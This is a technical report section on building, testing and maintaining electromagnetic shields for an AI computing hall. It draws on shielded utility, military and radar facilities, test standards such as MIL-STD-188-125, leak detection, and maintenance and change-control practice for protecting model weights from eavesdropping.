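ETS-Lindgren's *Utilizing BIM For Superior Project Execution* lists the parts of a shield in an unnamed regional company's 180,000-square-foot operations center, probably the same shield. Before construction, the trades put their pipes, ducts, beams and shielding into a shared 3D model to find clashes and locate every penetration. The next table scales the shell's parts to the reference hall by shield area.

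| Part | Operations center | Reference hall, scaled |
|---|---|---|
| Shield surface | 10,405 m² | 4,680 m² |
| Panels, 1.2 by 2.4 m | 3,500 | about 1,600 |
| Joint clamps | 15.2 km | 6.9 km |
| Clamp fasteners | 250,000 | about 112,000 |

That is one fastener for every 6 cm of clamp, and about twice the 55,000-screw minimum calculated for the reference hall from USACE's guide.

The shield has 162 penetrations for pipes, 19 for heating and ventilation, and 135 electrical filters rated from 10 to 1,200 amperes. Another 2,500 threaded rods pass through its ceiling, presumably to support the ceiling and anything hung from it. If each filter counts as one penetration, the rods account for almost nine in ten. An AI hall with heavy overhead pipes and power cables could avoid many of these holes by supporting the pipes and cables on floor-standing frames inside the shield.

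Surface area is some evidence that both documents describe the same building. A square two-story box 9 m high with 84,000 square feet of floor would have about 10,050 square meters of surface, close to the listed 10,405. The floors match less well, because the parts list includes only 975 square meters of welded floor, a quarter of that box's footprint. Panels may cover the rest. The welded plate is half an inch (12.7 mm) thick, nearly four times NAVFAC's default. A floor of that thickness in the reference hall would weigh about 180 tonnes, more than the hall's entire shield would weigh at 3.4 mm.

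### Date and cost

ETS-Lindgren worked with the architecture firm Page Southerland Page, now called Page. Page's brochure, *HEMP-IEMI Electromagnetic Shielding*, includes two large shielded control centers for utilities, one in Houston and one in Virginia. The Texas building is therefore probably the Houston one, although the case study's heading places it in Cedar Park, where ETS-Lindgren has its headquarters. The brochure says the building was completed in 2014, with an estimated construction cost of $40 million for the whole 180,000-square-foot structure.

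The published floor areas differ. Page's *Confidential Mission Critical Control Center* describes a shielded control center, operations space and offices totaling 107,000 square feet, plus a 73,000-square-foot backup data center. *About the Project*, from the construction company Tellepsen, describes a 160,000-square-foot utility center with a first phase of 83,000 square feet, almost the area given in the case study. Page's larger figure may include offices outside the shield.

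Page's description also suggests that the backup data center is outside the shield. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2014) seems to cover this data center. It lists a $33 million project to fit out a data center in the existing shell of a Houston utility building, with the same architect and no mention of shielding. It is unclear whether the $40 million includes this work, and no published figure gives the price of the shield separately.

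Page also placed the shielded areas as far as possible from places the public could reach, because the field from a portable weapon weakens with distance. An AI company with a large enough site could do the same against eavesdroppers at little extra cost.

### What the test established

ETS-Lindgren had the components tested in a laboratory, checked fasteners and welds during assembly, and measured the shielding section by section and again after the surrounding construction was complete. A team from Little Mountain Test Facility, a Boeing-managed US government laboratory in Utah, then ran its own tests using a modified version of MIL-STD-188-125. ETS-Lindgren reports that the shield met or exceeded the standard but does not publish the measurements or the modifications to the test standard.

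The Army opposed bolted panels partly because it thought their seams could not exceed 50 dB, but a shield with kilometers of clamped joint apparently reached the standard's 80 dB. If that result is right, modern panels may suit a hall that needs more than 50 dB. However, the building was new, and the Army also objected to the upkeep of bolted panels, which depends on how the joints age. There seem to be no public measurements from after the building opened.

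The test provides little evidence of how well the building protects secrets, given the gaps between the HEMP standard and TEMPEST needs. The building might work well as a TEMPEST shield, but its owner would need different measurements to know.

### Power density

The 6.5 MW supply averages 0.83 kW per square meter over the whole Texas building. The reference hall uses 5.6 kW per square meter, almost seven times as much. This ratio somewhat overstates the difference, because the Texas building's area includes offices and corridors, while the reference hall's includes only the room that holds the racks.

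| Facility | What the figure compares | kW per m² |
|---|---|---|
| Texas utility building | Power supply and whole building | 0.8 |
| Jukjeon data center, South Korea | Power supply and whole building | 1.0 |
| Two ordinary utility data centers in Texas | Computer load and computer-room floor | 0.8, expandable to 1.6 |
| SCIF data center | Cooling capacity and computer-room floor | 2.0 |
| Reference hall | Computer load and hall floor | 5.6 |

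The Jukjeon figure comes from LG CNS (2022), which announced a 100 MW supply for a 99,070-square-meter building. By this measure, the Texas building is close to a large conventional data center. Page designed the two ordinary utility data centers, whose computer rooms show how far AI racks have moved beyond earlier designs.

The SCIF data center, also in Page's brochure, occupies 4,400 square feet (409 square meters) at an undisclosed site. Page's renovation doubled its backed-up power capacity to 1,000 kVA, roughly a megawatt, and provided for 72 cooling units between the racks, with a total capacity of about 830 kW. The work was done in three phases while the rest of the room kept running. New power conduits had to cross the secure perimeter, so the designers specified nonconducting breaks in them to comply with SCIF rules. The room is evidence that a SCIF can hold about a megawatt of computing,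 but Page does not mention a radio-frequency shield, so it does not show that anyone has shielded a room at that density.

Power per square meter of shield may be more useful to a shield designer than power per square meter of floor, because it indicates how closely the filters, pipes and vents must be packed. The Texas building has about 0.65 kW of supply per square meter of shield, based on an estimated surface of 10,050 square meters, and the reference hall has 2.1 kW. The hall's total power is only about one and a half times the Texas supply. Fitting the penetrations into less than half as much shield and removing heat from the racks continuously are bigger steps than the increase in power.

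### Military command centers and power plants

US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, has a much larger building at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. *USSTRATCOM Replacement Facility*, by Kiewit, one of the builders, lists an area of 915,794 square feet, a workforce of 3,754 and both TEMPEST and HEMP protection. The shield probably covers only part of the building. *USSTRATCOM Command and Control Facility*, by the designer, HDR, mentions HEMP shielding only for the Global Operations Center and lists two secure data centers separately. Construction Magazine's *HDR Receives SAME National Merit Award for US Strategic Command Headquarters* describes the operations center as a building within a building.

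The USSTRATCOM facility is the only large case here with a claim of TEMPEST protection, but the public descriptions do not give the protected area, its electrical load or any test result. The U.S. Army's *USSTRATCOM's new home nears completion* puts the cost of the whole facility at $617 million, after nearly six years of construction. The DoD Office of Inspector General examined a 16-month delay and a 10 percent cost increase on the project, but neither should be attributed to the shield without evidence.

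The Long Range Discrimination Radar, a missile-tracking radar at Clear, Alaska, has several shielded buildings. *CLR039a LRDR CP#1*, a page by the contractor UNIT COMPANY, describes a 50,000-square-foot mission control facility with HEMP shielding, a steel frame and an insulated metal skin. It also lists groundwater cooling wells but does not describe how the water crosses the shield.

The same contractor helped build the radar's backup power plant. *Unit-ASRC Construction Wins $129M Army Contract to Build Radar System Power Plant* (McDaniel, 2019) reports a contract worth up to $128.6 million, with a HEMP shield to protect the diesel generators and their controls. Unit Company's *CLR039C LRDR CP#3* adds that the plant has a steel frame and insulated metal panels, but doesn't give its output in megawatts. Diesel engines need large flows of air and produce hot exhaust, so the plant is another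 sign that builders can handle openings for both in a shielded building. All the infrastructure supporting the radar cost $347.5 million, according to the U.S. Army's *Fielding event marks end of radar construction by Army engineers in Alaska*.

Clear is also the only one of these sites with public records of its shielding after construction. SAM Daily (2021) lists a $3.5 million contract, awarded that August, to maintain and monitor the shields. In 2024, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers sought firms to maintain the shielding quarterly, investigate and repair faults, and treat corrosion (*CLR063 LRDR Campus HMHS*, 2024). The planned work also included new protected compartments for variable frequency drives, the electronics that control motor speed. An AI hall's cooling pumps and fans would probably use many of these drives.

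The shielded center that Page completed in Virginia in 2016 covers 110,000 square feet. It is likely the $80 million operations center of the same size described in Greater Richmond Partnership's *Henrico Planning Commission approves new Dominion facility* (2014). The match is not certain because Dominion Virginia Power's *Electric Transmission System Resiliency and Security Measures* (2014) lists pulse protection among the measures for its substations but not for the new center.

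| Facility | Floor area | Electrical load | Shielding claimed | Construction | Tester | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas utility building | 7,800 m² | 6.5 MW supply | Meets MIL-STD-188-125 | Panel walls, welded floor | Little Mountain | Probably part of a $40 million building |
| Virginia utility center | 10,200 m² | Not stated | Pulse shielding, no level given | Not stated | Not stated | Probably $80 million |
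| Strategic Command headquarters | 85,100 m², shielded part not stated | Not stated | HEMP and TEMPEST, no level given | Shielded center inside a larger building | Not stated | $617 million in total |
| Clear mission control | 4,600 m² | Not stated | HEMP, no level given | Steel frame, metal skin | Not stated | Part of $347.5 million |
| Clear power plant | Not stated | Not stated | HEMP, no level given | Steel frame, metal panels | Not stated | Contract of up to $128.6 million |

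Only the Texas case has a stated load, a named standard and a named tester. The other cases add evidence that contractors can build large shields, but almost none about how well those shields work.

### Factory-built rooms and existing buildings

An owner may not need to build a whole shielded hall on site. Armag's *HEMP/RF Shielded Enclosures* advertises factory-built rooms of welded quarter-inch steel for data centers and other uses, with up to 10,000 square feet (929 square meters) inside, ten times the limit the Army gave for standard modular enclosures in 1990. At the reference hall's power density, a room that size would hold about 5 MW of computing. Armag guarantees that its enclosures exceed the military pulse standard, but it does not name a finished data center or describe how a room would remove 5 MW of heat.

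Shielding an existing building is harder. In 2014 and 2015, Page assessed two utility control centers on the US Atlantic coast and concluded that major changes to the buildings would cost too much. For the larger one, in a dense city, it recommended turning an unused storage area into a small shielded control room for a skeleton crew to use in emergencies. For the other, it suggested metal cladding, filters on the generator supply and foil-backed wallboard. An AI company with a running data center would face the same problem, and would probably do better to build a shielded room inside it than to shield the whole building.

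Large shields are uncommon even in South Korea, where a nuclear-armed neighbor gives the government a strong reason to build them. *EMP 방호대책과 소요 기술* (이, 2013), a Korean survey of electromagnetic-pulse (EMP) protection, cites press reports that about 220 major military sites needed protection and only seven had it or were building it. *EMP 방호 대책 기술(방호 시설 정비 유지 기법)* (이, 2014) describes damaged shielding at poorly maintained sites. *An Experimental Study on the Development of EMP Shielding Concrete* (Min and Cho, 2021) cites a count of 12 protected facilities in the country as of 2017. Only two of about 400 key information and communications facilities had protection.

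## Test evidence: finding leaks and proving the shield works

A seam can look perfect and still leak, so builders test a shield several times in different ways. During construction, they inspect the welds and search the seams with a leak detector. When the shield is complete, they measure its shielding with antennas on both sides of the wall. For shields against a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, they also inject large currents into the wires that cross the shield.

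### Inspecting the welds

NAVFAC has a qualified welder examine each seam for surface faults, using a magnifier under bright light, during welding and again after cleaning the seam with a wire brush. Ultrasound or X-rays could also find faults inside the metal, but NAVFAC warns that these tests are costly and leaves them optional. Structural welds that concrete will cover need an extra check with either a dye that seeps into cracks or magnetic particles that gather at them.

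IIT Research Institute's *Cost Assessment for Shielding of C3 Type Facilities* (1980), a study for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, estimated that this work would take about 1,000 hours of labor, including supervision of the welders, for a building 18 m wide, 61 m long and 6 m high. The reference hall has nearly 1.5 times as much shield, so at the same rate it would need roughly 1,500 hours.

### Searching the seams with a leak detector

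The leak detector, also called SELDS (shielded enclosure leak detection system), uses an oscillator to drive a current of about 100 kHz across the outside of the shield while a tester inside runs a hand-held probe along every seam. At that frequency the skin depth in mild steel is about 0.05 mm, so the current can't get through intact metal. A crack forces the current to go around it and lets some of the magnetic field through to the probe. NAVFAC has the tester mark any point where the reading jumps by more than 10 dB. Welders then repair the seam and the tester checks it again.

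A crack that runs parallel to the current barely disturbs it, so testers have to repeat the search with the current flowing in other directions. IIT Research Institute recommends three searches, each with the oscillator connected to a different pair of diagonally opposite corners. NAVFAC requires connecting it to two such pairs.

The reference hall is too large to test from its eight corners alone. NAVFAC allows at most 20 m between connections and 400 square meters per test area, so the hall's surface must be divided into about 22 areas. The connecting wires, which end in lockable cabinets, can be at most 45 m long, so a hall 60 m long would probably need at least two cabinets. Wires under the floor are hard to add later.

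The probing itself is quick. IIT Research Institute assumed that a tester covers 1 foot (0.3 m) of seam per second on the floor and lower walls, and half that speed on the ceiling and upper walls. Each of these two areas has about half of the hall's seams.

| Seam length in the reference hall | One search | Three searches |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 km, with sheets of 1.2 by 3 m | 7.5 hours | 23 hours |
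| 9 km, with smaller sheets and many welded fittings | 12 hours | 37 hours |

One tester could therefore probe everything in about a week, but moving lifts, reconnecting wires and retesting repairs would add time. IIT Research Institute left repairs out of its estimate because it had no information on how often seams are defective. There still seems to be little public data on defect rates, so it is hard to predict when a large shield will be finished.

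The 10 dB rule finds sudden changes, so a seam that leaks evenly along its length might pass. This is a bigger worry with clamped panels than with welds, because a crew could set every screw to the wrong torque.

A more serious limit is the test frequency. IIT Research Institute warns that results at 100 kHz cannot predict shielding at very different frequencies. A radio wave at 100 kHz is 3 km long, so a 6 cm crack is tiny by comparison. At 2.6 GHz, the frequency of the *Kraken* leak, the same crack is half a wavelength long and can work as an efficient antenna. The test can also overstate a leak. Two overlapping sheets with a film of rust between them may leak at 100 kHz, but at gigahertz frequencies they act as a capacitor and current crosses the joint easily. The leak detector is therefore useful for finding bad seams, but not for measuring how well the shield works.

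### Measuring the finished shield with antennas

To rate a shield, testers compare the signal between two antennas with and without the shield in the way. The most detailed public procedure is in the Department of Defense's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities* (1998), the 1998 edition of MIL-STD-188-125-1:

1. The testers set up the antennas 3.05 m apart, with nothing but the ground to reflect waves within about 9 m. They record the received voltage V₀ at each test frequency.
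2. They put the transmitter outside the shield, about 2 m from the steel, and the receiver inside, 1 m from the steel. They record the new voltage V₁.
3. They convert the ratio V₀/V₁ to decibels, which gives the shielding effectiveness.
4. They turn both antennas by 90 degrees and repeat the measurement, because a long crack lets through waves of one polarization much more easily than the other.

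Testers divide the shield into areas no larger than 3.05 m square and measure at the center of each. The reference hall has 520 of these areas, with 200 on the floor, 200 on the ceiling and 120 on the walls. Each area needs readings at 380 frequencies between 10 kHz and 1 GHz, in two polarizations. That makes 760 readings per area and nearly 400,000 for the hall.

Every penetration also needs its own test point, while a floor that rests on soil is excluded because nobody can put an antenna under it. With 100 penetrations and the floor excluded, the hall has 420 test positions and needs about 320,000 readings. A computer can step through the frequencies quickly, so moving the antennas takes most of the time. Covering the frequency range requires three types of antenna, each in two orientations, so each position needs six setups. At 10 minutes per setup, the job takes 420 hours, or more than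 ten weeks for one crew. The two rounds of measurements that NAVFAC requires would take about twice as long. Extra crews would save time if they used different frequencies to avoid picking up each other's signals.

NAVFAC's guide follows the same standard but places each antenna only 30 cm from the steel for plane-wave tests, which cover the higher frequencies. It also calls for test points every 3 m along the seams, or at least 1,800 points in the reference hall, though with far fewer frequencies at each. USACE's 2007 guide suggested eight or nine frequencies between 14 kHz and 18 GHz. The 2026 guide leaves blanks for the designer to fill in.

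These differences affect how much space the building needs around the shield. NAVFAC recommends a 1 m gap, which is enough for its own antenna positions, but the Department of Defense requires at least 1.5 m for the transmitter. The differences also affect the test result, because an antenna close to the shield picks up a small local leak more strongly than one farther away. A contract that specifies 100 dB should therefore also specify the test method.

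### Which limits apply

IEEE's *Method for Measuring the Effectiveness of Electromagnetic Shielding Enclosures* (2006), known as IEEE 299, covers 9 kHz to 18 GHz and can extend to 100 GHz. It leaves the test frequencies and the passing level to the enclosure's owner, so a claim that a shield passed IEEE 299 means little without those numbers. IEEE has since made the standard inactive, an administrative step it takes when a standard goes ten years without revision, so the change doesn't imply a fault in the method.

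For secure rooms, the National Security Agency's specification NSA 94-106 sets a fixed requirement that reaches 10 GHz.

| Document | Frequency range | Shielding required |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-188-125-1, 1998 edition | 10 kHz to 1 GHz | 20 dB at 10 kHz, rising to 80 dB from 10 MHz |
| NAVFAC guide, 2026 defaults | 14 kHz to 1 GHz | 100 dB |
| NSA 94-106 | Up to 10 GHz | 100 dB over most of the range |
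| IEEE 299 | 9 kHz to 18 GHz | Set by the owner |

The military pass rule is better suited to protecting against a nuclear pulse than against eavesdropping. A shield can fall short at some test frequencies and still pass, provided it never does so at three in a row and no more than 10 percent of the readings in any tenfold frequency range fall short. These shortfalls hardly matter against a nuclear pulse, which spreads its energy over a wide range of frequencies, but an eavesdropper may need only one. The owner of an AI hall should therefore list the clock frequencies of its chips and require the shield to pass at each of them.

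Testing up to 10 GHz, with test frequencies as dense as in the 1998 standard, would add 150 frequencies and a fourth type of antenna, raising the estimate from 420 to 560 hours. High-frequency antennas also have narrower beams, so testers may need more positions to cover the same wall.

NAVFAC warns that testers need permission from the Federal Communications Commission or the military's spectrum office to transmit, and that military approval can take a very long time. *Kraken*'s 2,565 MHz lies in a band that US mobile networks use, so testers may have to use a neighboring frequency instead.

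In 2021, the Department of Defense replaced the 1998 edition with MIL-STD-188-125-1A, whose full text does not seem to be public. GlobalSpec's catalog entry, *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based Facilities* (2021), marks it "CONT.DIST", apparently for controlled distribution. The title no longer limits the standard to command and intelligence facilities. According to the catalog's summary, the standard does not require a particular design, and a facility's operational authority decides whether any damage or malfunction during a test would have aborted the mission.

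The revision seems to have kept the basic test methods. A draft US tender on BidNet Direct, for testing a building of about 16,200 square meters under the new edition, calls for shielding measurements, pulse injection and "continuous wave immersion", in which testers cover the building with a weak radio field and measure the response inside. That building has nine times the reference hall's floor area, so the government evidently considers tests at this scale feasible. The decibel limits may have changed, so a company should get the current text before writing limits into a contract.

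### Injecting pulses into the wires

Antenna tests are a poor check on filters because a filter has to stop signals that arrive along a wire. Under the 1998 standard, testers inject three pulses into each conductor of an outside power line, at the filter's outer terminal.

| Pulse | Peak current | Rise time | Width at half its peak | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2,500 A | Up to 20 ns | 500 to 550 ns | At most 10 A gets inside, with no damage |
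| Intermediate | 250 A | Up to 1.5 µs | 3 to 5 ms | No damage or loss of performance |
| Long | 1,000 A (target) | Up to 0.2 s | 20 to 25 s | No damage or loss of performance |

Once the building is operating, testers also drive a short pulse of 5,000 A into all the conductors of a cable at once. If the reference hall has 20 filter cabinets with four conductors each, testing the conductors individually takes at least 240 pulses on its own. The Department of Defense cautions that the procedure can't eliminate the risk of damaging a filter or the equipment behind it. NAVFAC advises designers to avoid the full set of pulse tests unless the facility's user insists.

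An AI hall that only has to keep secrets can probably skip these tests, because they don't check for kilohertz leaks. Testers could more usefully send a weak signal into each installed filter from the rack side, at frequencies from 14 kHz upward, and measure how much reaches the supply side. The manufacturer will have measured the filter's insertion loss, but a factory test can't reveal a bad joint between the cabinet and the shield. Testers should repeat the measurement when the hall is drawing full power, in case the inductors saturate.

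### Floors, reflections and noise

The only evidence for the 200 floor areas that antennas can't reach comes from the weld inspection and the leak detector, which operates at a frequency about 26,000 times lower than that of the *Kraken* leak. The lack of antenna measurements matters less for secrecy here than it would for a wall, because soil absorbs microwaves and a listener can seldom get under a building. An owner who wants to measure the floor could build it over a crawl space at least 1.5 m deep, but the structure would then have to carry the racks without support from the ground.

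Reflections inside the hall can also make test results misleading. Testers calibrate their antennas in the open, then put the receiver inside a steel enclosure whose walls reflect nearly all of the signal. The reference hall resonates at about 5.6 MHz and at many higher frequencies. Reflected waves add up in some places and cancel in others, and at 2.6 GHz the strong and weak spots are about 6 cm apart. A receiver in a weak spot makes the shield look better than it is. Signal from a leaking door can also fill the hall and make an intact wall at the far end appear to leak.

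NAVFAC's remedy is to take the receiving antenna off its stand after each fixed reading and wave it near the wall on a nonconducting rod. This finds the strongest signal near each test point but adds manual work at hundreds of positions, many near the ceiling.

Periodic retests of the shield normally take place while the racks are running, when noise is worst. The Department of Defense tells sites to restrict noisy equipment during acceptance measurements, but in an AI hall that equipment is the computing hardware, and switching it off stops the hall's work. The 1998 standard lets testers shift a test frequency to avoid a noise spike, or disregard a failed reading if they can show that unavoidable noise caused it. Because the racks are noisiest at their own clock frequencies, these allowances could exclude the most important readings.

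Testers can avoid much of this by swapping the antennas, putting the transmitter inside and the receiver outside, so that the shield protects the receiver from the racks' noise. The receiver then picks up signals from phone masts and other outside transmitters, but testers can usually find gaps between them. It is still best to take a complete set of high-frequency measurements before the first rack arrives.

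IIT Research Institute also suggests recording a baseline by measuring the signal at points inside the building before and after the equipment goes in. Testers can then tell from later readings at the same points whether the shield has become worse, even if reflections make the absolute figures unreliable. An AI hall would need a new baseline after each change of racks, because the racks also reflect and absorb waves.

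### Built-in monitors

A shield can start to leak the day after it passes its test, so the 1998 standard requires built-in equipment that can at least roughly detect leakage. USACE's 2007 guide describes a leak detector with permanent wires that connect to several points on the shield, or form loops along its surface, and run to a locked box outside. If the owner leaves an oscillator running and adds fixed sensors inside, the system becomes a continuous alarm that could report an open door or a badly broken seam within seconds.

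A monitor of this kind would miss much of what a tester can find. The magnetic field from a small crack falls roughly with the cube of distance, so a sensor 3 m away receives a signal about 100 dB weaker than a probe held 6 cm from the crack. The monitor also can't check the power filters, because its current flows over the steel and not along the power conductors. At 100 kHz, it predicts gigahertz leaks no better than the portable detector does.

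The racks' power supplies switch at frequencies similar to the monitor's, so they could also drown out its signal. The designer could choose a quieter frequency or add a code to the signal so that the receiver can pick it out. Either change needs a trial with the racks running, and another with every new generation of power supplies.

The racks' own emissions could serve as a test signal at high frequencies. An owner could install receivers just outside the shield, tuned to the chips' clock frequencies, to catch a vent or door seal that had begun to leak at 2.6 GHz. The receivers could not measure the shielding in decibels, because the strength of the racks' emissions varies with their workload. The owner can match an eavesdropper who averages months of recordings by averaging for just as long, from much closer to the wall.

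## Maintenance evidence: how shields degrade and what keeps them sound

A computer works just as well when its shield leaks, so its users have no reason to notice the leak. Lee Won-gil, a technical adviser at a South Korean shielding company, made this point in 2014 about military shelters, where staff may not learn that the protection has decayed until a nuclear pulse damages the equipment. Staff at an AI hall would not get even that late warning, because an eavesdropper's recording leaves no trace.

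이 gives two examples of neglect. At one site, the shielding membrane connecting the shielded rooms had a damaged patch that could let a pulse in. At another, workers adding equipment had cut through the steel ceiling and run unfiltered power and signal cables through the hole. Defense ministry figures from 2012, reproduced by 이, show that only three of 221 military units had completed protection. If the damaged sites were among those three, serious faults had appeared in a very small and probably recent group of buildings. The company had applied for a patent on a shield monitor, so it had a commercial interest in drawing attention to poor maintenance.

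### How the parts wear out

Doors usually degrade first. Each spring finger has to touch clean metal, but dirt or corrosion can insulate it and a knock can bend or break it. If the fingers are 1 cm wide, six bad ones side by side in both rows leave a slot long enough to radiate efficiently at the frequency of the *Kraken* leak. In *Design and Specification Process*, the Army therefore asks for doors that shield 10 dB better than the rest of the facility.

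The Army's 1990 pamphlet is inconsistent about the alternative, a sliding door sealed by compressed air. Its chapter *Design and Specification Process* describes frequent breakdowns, but according to *Protection Maintenance and Surveillance*, these doors need far less maintenance than doors with spring fingers. Both could be true if the sliding door needs little routine care but is hard to repair. Neither chapter gives failure counts.

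Corrosion degrades a clamped seam more easily than a welded one, because a thin film between two clamped surfaces can be enough to insulate them, whereas a weld has to corrode through. Screws also loosen as the steel warms and cools and as pumps and fans vibrate. The Army's preventive maintenance for demountable enclosures includes taking the seams apart and cleaning them. If the reference hall used panels like those in the Texas operations center, it would have nearly 7 km of clamped joint, much of it behind running racks. Just checking the 112,000 fasteners, at 10 seconds each, would take about 310 hours.

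Honeycomb vents are fragile, and a ladder or a vacuum cleaner nozzle could tear a 5 cm hole in one. Crushing the cells mainly restricts airflow, but a tear joins many narrow tubes into one wide one, which blocks radio signals less well. By the waveguide formula, a 5 cm hole through honeycomb 2.5 cm deep would weaken a 2.6 GHz signal by only about 11 dB.

A power filter can lose much of its shielding without interrupting the power if one of its capacitors fails open, because that capacitor stops diverting signals to the shield. Staff notice a shorted capacitor because it trips a breaker or burns the filter. By Parsons and Jephcott's rule of thumb, a five-component filter with three capacitors and two coils would drop from 100 dB at 14 kHz to about 80 dB if an end capacitor failed open, or to about 60 dB if the middle one did, because the two coils would then act as one.

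The owner of an AI hall could look for this fault with an ammeter. The capacitors of a 1,250-ampere filter draw 166 amperes at ETS-Lindgren's upper limit, even when the racks are off. If one of three equal capacitors failed open, the current would fall by about 55 amperes. Capacitors often contain many small units, and losing one of these would be harder to detect.

The Army also lists faults that begin with poor design or installation. High-power filters can leak insulating oil, overheat when the phases carry unequal loads, or fail because someone installed them backwards.

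Unapproved cables can ruin a shield in minutes. People reportedly sometimes run telephone or television antenna wires through air vents and fiber tubes because the opening is already there. In an AI hall, a technician might do the same with a temporary network cable or a temperature sensor wire. Steel-armored fiber cable is easier to install by mistake because it looks much like the metal-free cable that belongs in the tube.

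### A maintenance schedule

이 bases his maintenance schedule on the US standard MIL-STD-188-125-1. The leak tests in the table use either the portable leak detector or a monitor built into the shield.

| Part | Every month | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| Walls and seams | Look for rust, cracks and unapproved wires | Measure the shielding every year |
| Doors | Clean the contacts, lubricate the knife edge, tighten the latch and test the alarm | Leak test every quarter; replace all finger stock and gaskets every year |
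| Equipment hatch | Look for rust and missing bolts | Leak test every quarter; fit a new gasket and retest after every opening |
| Air vents and fiber tubes | Look for wires, damage and rust | Leak test the welds every quarter; measure all of them every year |
| Water pipes | No monthly check | Inspect the welds every year, or every quarter where moisture condenses on them |
| Power filters | Check the case, screws and gasket | Inspect the inside every six months; leak test the welds every year |
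| Whole shield | No monthly check | Full retest every five to seven years |

이 calls for an extra check after an earthquake, a blow to the shield or a severe temperature change, and has staff inspect a filter whenever its circuit breaker trips. The Army suggests testing for lightning damage after a thunderstorm.

Most of this work needs little specialist skill. 이 expects one technician to check the waveguides in about three hours a month, including preparation. He proposes 12 to 16 hours of classes for maintenance staff, followed by one or two weeks of on-the-job training, and two to four hours of classes for equipment operators. But on-site staff usually can't weld well enough, so an AI company would have to bring outside welders into its most secure room, or train and clear its own.

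NAVFAC has the contractor supply site-specific maintenance instructions, a leak detector, a spare filter of each type and, by default, one spare set of finger stock for each hinged door. Civilian guidance is much less detailed. CISA (2019) recommends a maintenance and surveillance program for operators who need a higher level of protection.

### Why an AI hall needs shorter intervals

A nuclear pulse is so brief that a door that is faulty for 5 percent of the year has a 5 percent chance of being faulty when a pulse arrives at a random time. An eavesdropper, however, can record all year and benefit from the whole period when the door leaks. With quarterly tests, a fault that starts at a random time between two tests goes undetected for about six and a half weeks on average.

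That may be long enough for an attack. If recording time scales as in the earlier *Kraken* estimate, a 20 dB loss of shielding would shorten a ten-year attack to about five weeks. The owner could test the doors monthly, or rely on permanent receivers outside them to catch large leaks sooner.

Door maintenance should also depend on use. An AI hall's door that opens 100 times a day would take 67 days to reach the number of openings that USACE's lifetime requirement implies for a military door in a year. If yearly replacement of the finger stock suits the military door, the AI hall's door needs new finger stock about every two months, and NAVFAC's single spare set would not last long. NAVFAC already has the security system count door openings, so the owner can schedule maintenance from that count.

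Pipes need more frequent checks too. One source recommends quarterly inspections in climates where moisture condenses on the welds, but the cold pipes that feed an AI hall's cooling coils can collect moisture in any climate.

### Controlling changes to the shield

The Army's *Protection Maintenance and Surveillance* describes the typical uncontrolled change as a hole drilled through the shield for a cable. To prevent such changes, it calls for someone with HEMP and TEMPEST expertise to review every proposed engineering change. Reviewing every change is a heavy burden in a building where technicians replace racks, cooling loops and network cables every few years, so the company needs clear rules about which changes require review.

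Replacing a server, or a hose that lies entirely inside the hall, usually doesn't affect the shield, but changing other plumbing can. If the design relies on 5 m of water-filled metal pipe to absorb microwaves, replacing part of that pipe with rubber hose shortens the absorber. A new coolant additive can also change the absorption. Racks that draw more current can saturate the filters' inductors, and new chips may emit at frequencies at which the shield hasn't been tested. The list of critical items should therefore include the pipe run, the approved coolant, the filters' maximum load and the highest frequency in the acceptance test.

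*HEMP Shielded Door* (2022), a US military guide specification, defines repair separately from modification. The distinction is useful for the whole hall. Trained staff can replace worn finger stock with the same part under a standing procedure. A new hole, or a different part, should go through these steps:

1. The person who wants the change submits a drawing and explains why existing spare pipes, filters or fiber tubes can't do the job.
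2. A shielding engineer reviews it, and the company's shield manager approves or refuses it in writing.
3. Operators remove the weights and encryption keys from the racks before anyone opens the shield.
4. A qualified welder does the work, and an inspector checks every new weld with the leak detector.
5. Testers measure the changed area at the chips' clock frequencies and compare the results with the original measurements.
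6. The shield manager updates the drawings and the list of penetrations before the weights return.

Only the shield manager should have authority to cut or drill the shield, and that manager should not report to the person responsible for getting new racks running on time. A monthly inspection should compare every visible hole with the approved list. The inspection can't cover the 38 percent of the shield under the concrete floor, so drilling into the floor needs especially strict control.

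### Maintenance with the racks running

Technicians can do much of the routine work while the hall operates. They can look for rust, tighten bolts, clean contacts, and replace the finger stock on one vestibule door while the other stays shut. They need space between the racks and the shield to reach the walls. They can also use the leak detector during operation if noise from the racks' power supplies doesn't mask its signal.

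Filter inspections are harder to do safely. They require staff to open the filter case every six months and look for swelling, leaks and heat discoloration, normally with the power on. In the reference hall, a short circuit at 480 volts could produce a current of 50,000 amperes, and the resulting arc could kill an inspector. With two power feeds, operators can instead disconnect one cabinet and let its racks draw from the other feed.

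In the Army's cabinet design, the filters share a compartment with the filtered cables. When the cabinet is outside the hall, an inspector who opens that compartment opens the shield, and radio signals can leak even with the power disconnected. Inspecting 20 such cabinets twice a year would open the shield 40 times a year. The owner can avoid this by having the compartment open into the hall, or by giving the filter room its own shielded walls and door.

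Cutting the shell or opening the large equipment hatch should wait until the weights and keys are gone. The racks could keep running during the work, using a public model, as long as the work does not endanger them or the people nearby.

A full retest needs more planning. 이 starts preparations six months ahead, has staff fix every known fault first and agrees the downtime with them. His retest includes pulse tests on every filter. An AI hall concerned only with eavesdropping could use weak-signal tests instead. If the owner replaces all the racks every four years, the best time for a retest is after the old racks leave and before the new ones arrive. Four crews would need about three weeks for one set of antenna measurements, based on the earlier estimate of 420 to 560 hours.

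The Army's account of Safeguard, a US missile defense system, describes a quicker test that could be used between full retests. Maintenance testers checked doors, seams, shield surfaces and penetrations at only two frequencies, 200 kHz and 3 GHz, and compared the results with those of the acceptance tests to find deterioration. The higher frequency is close to that of the *Kraken* leak, so a similar test would suit an AI hall better than the leak detector alone. At 10 minutes per antenna setup, with two antenna types in two orientations each, testing 100 penetrations would take about 67 hours.

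### The missing failure rates

No public audit or field survey seems to give failure rates for older shielded buildings. 이 says the full retest is partly meant to measure how fast protection decays, but he gives no results. The Army's criticism of bolted seams and IIT Research Institute's 1980 estimate of upkeep costs don't include failure rates for seams either.

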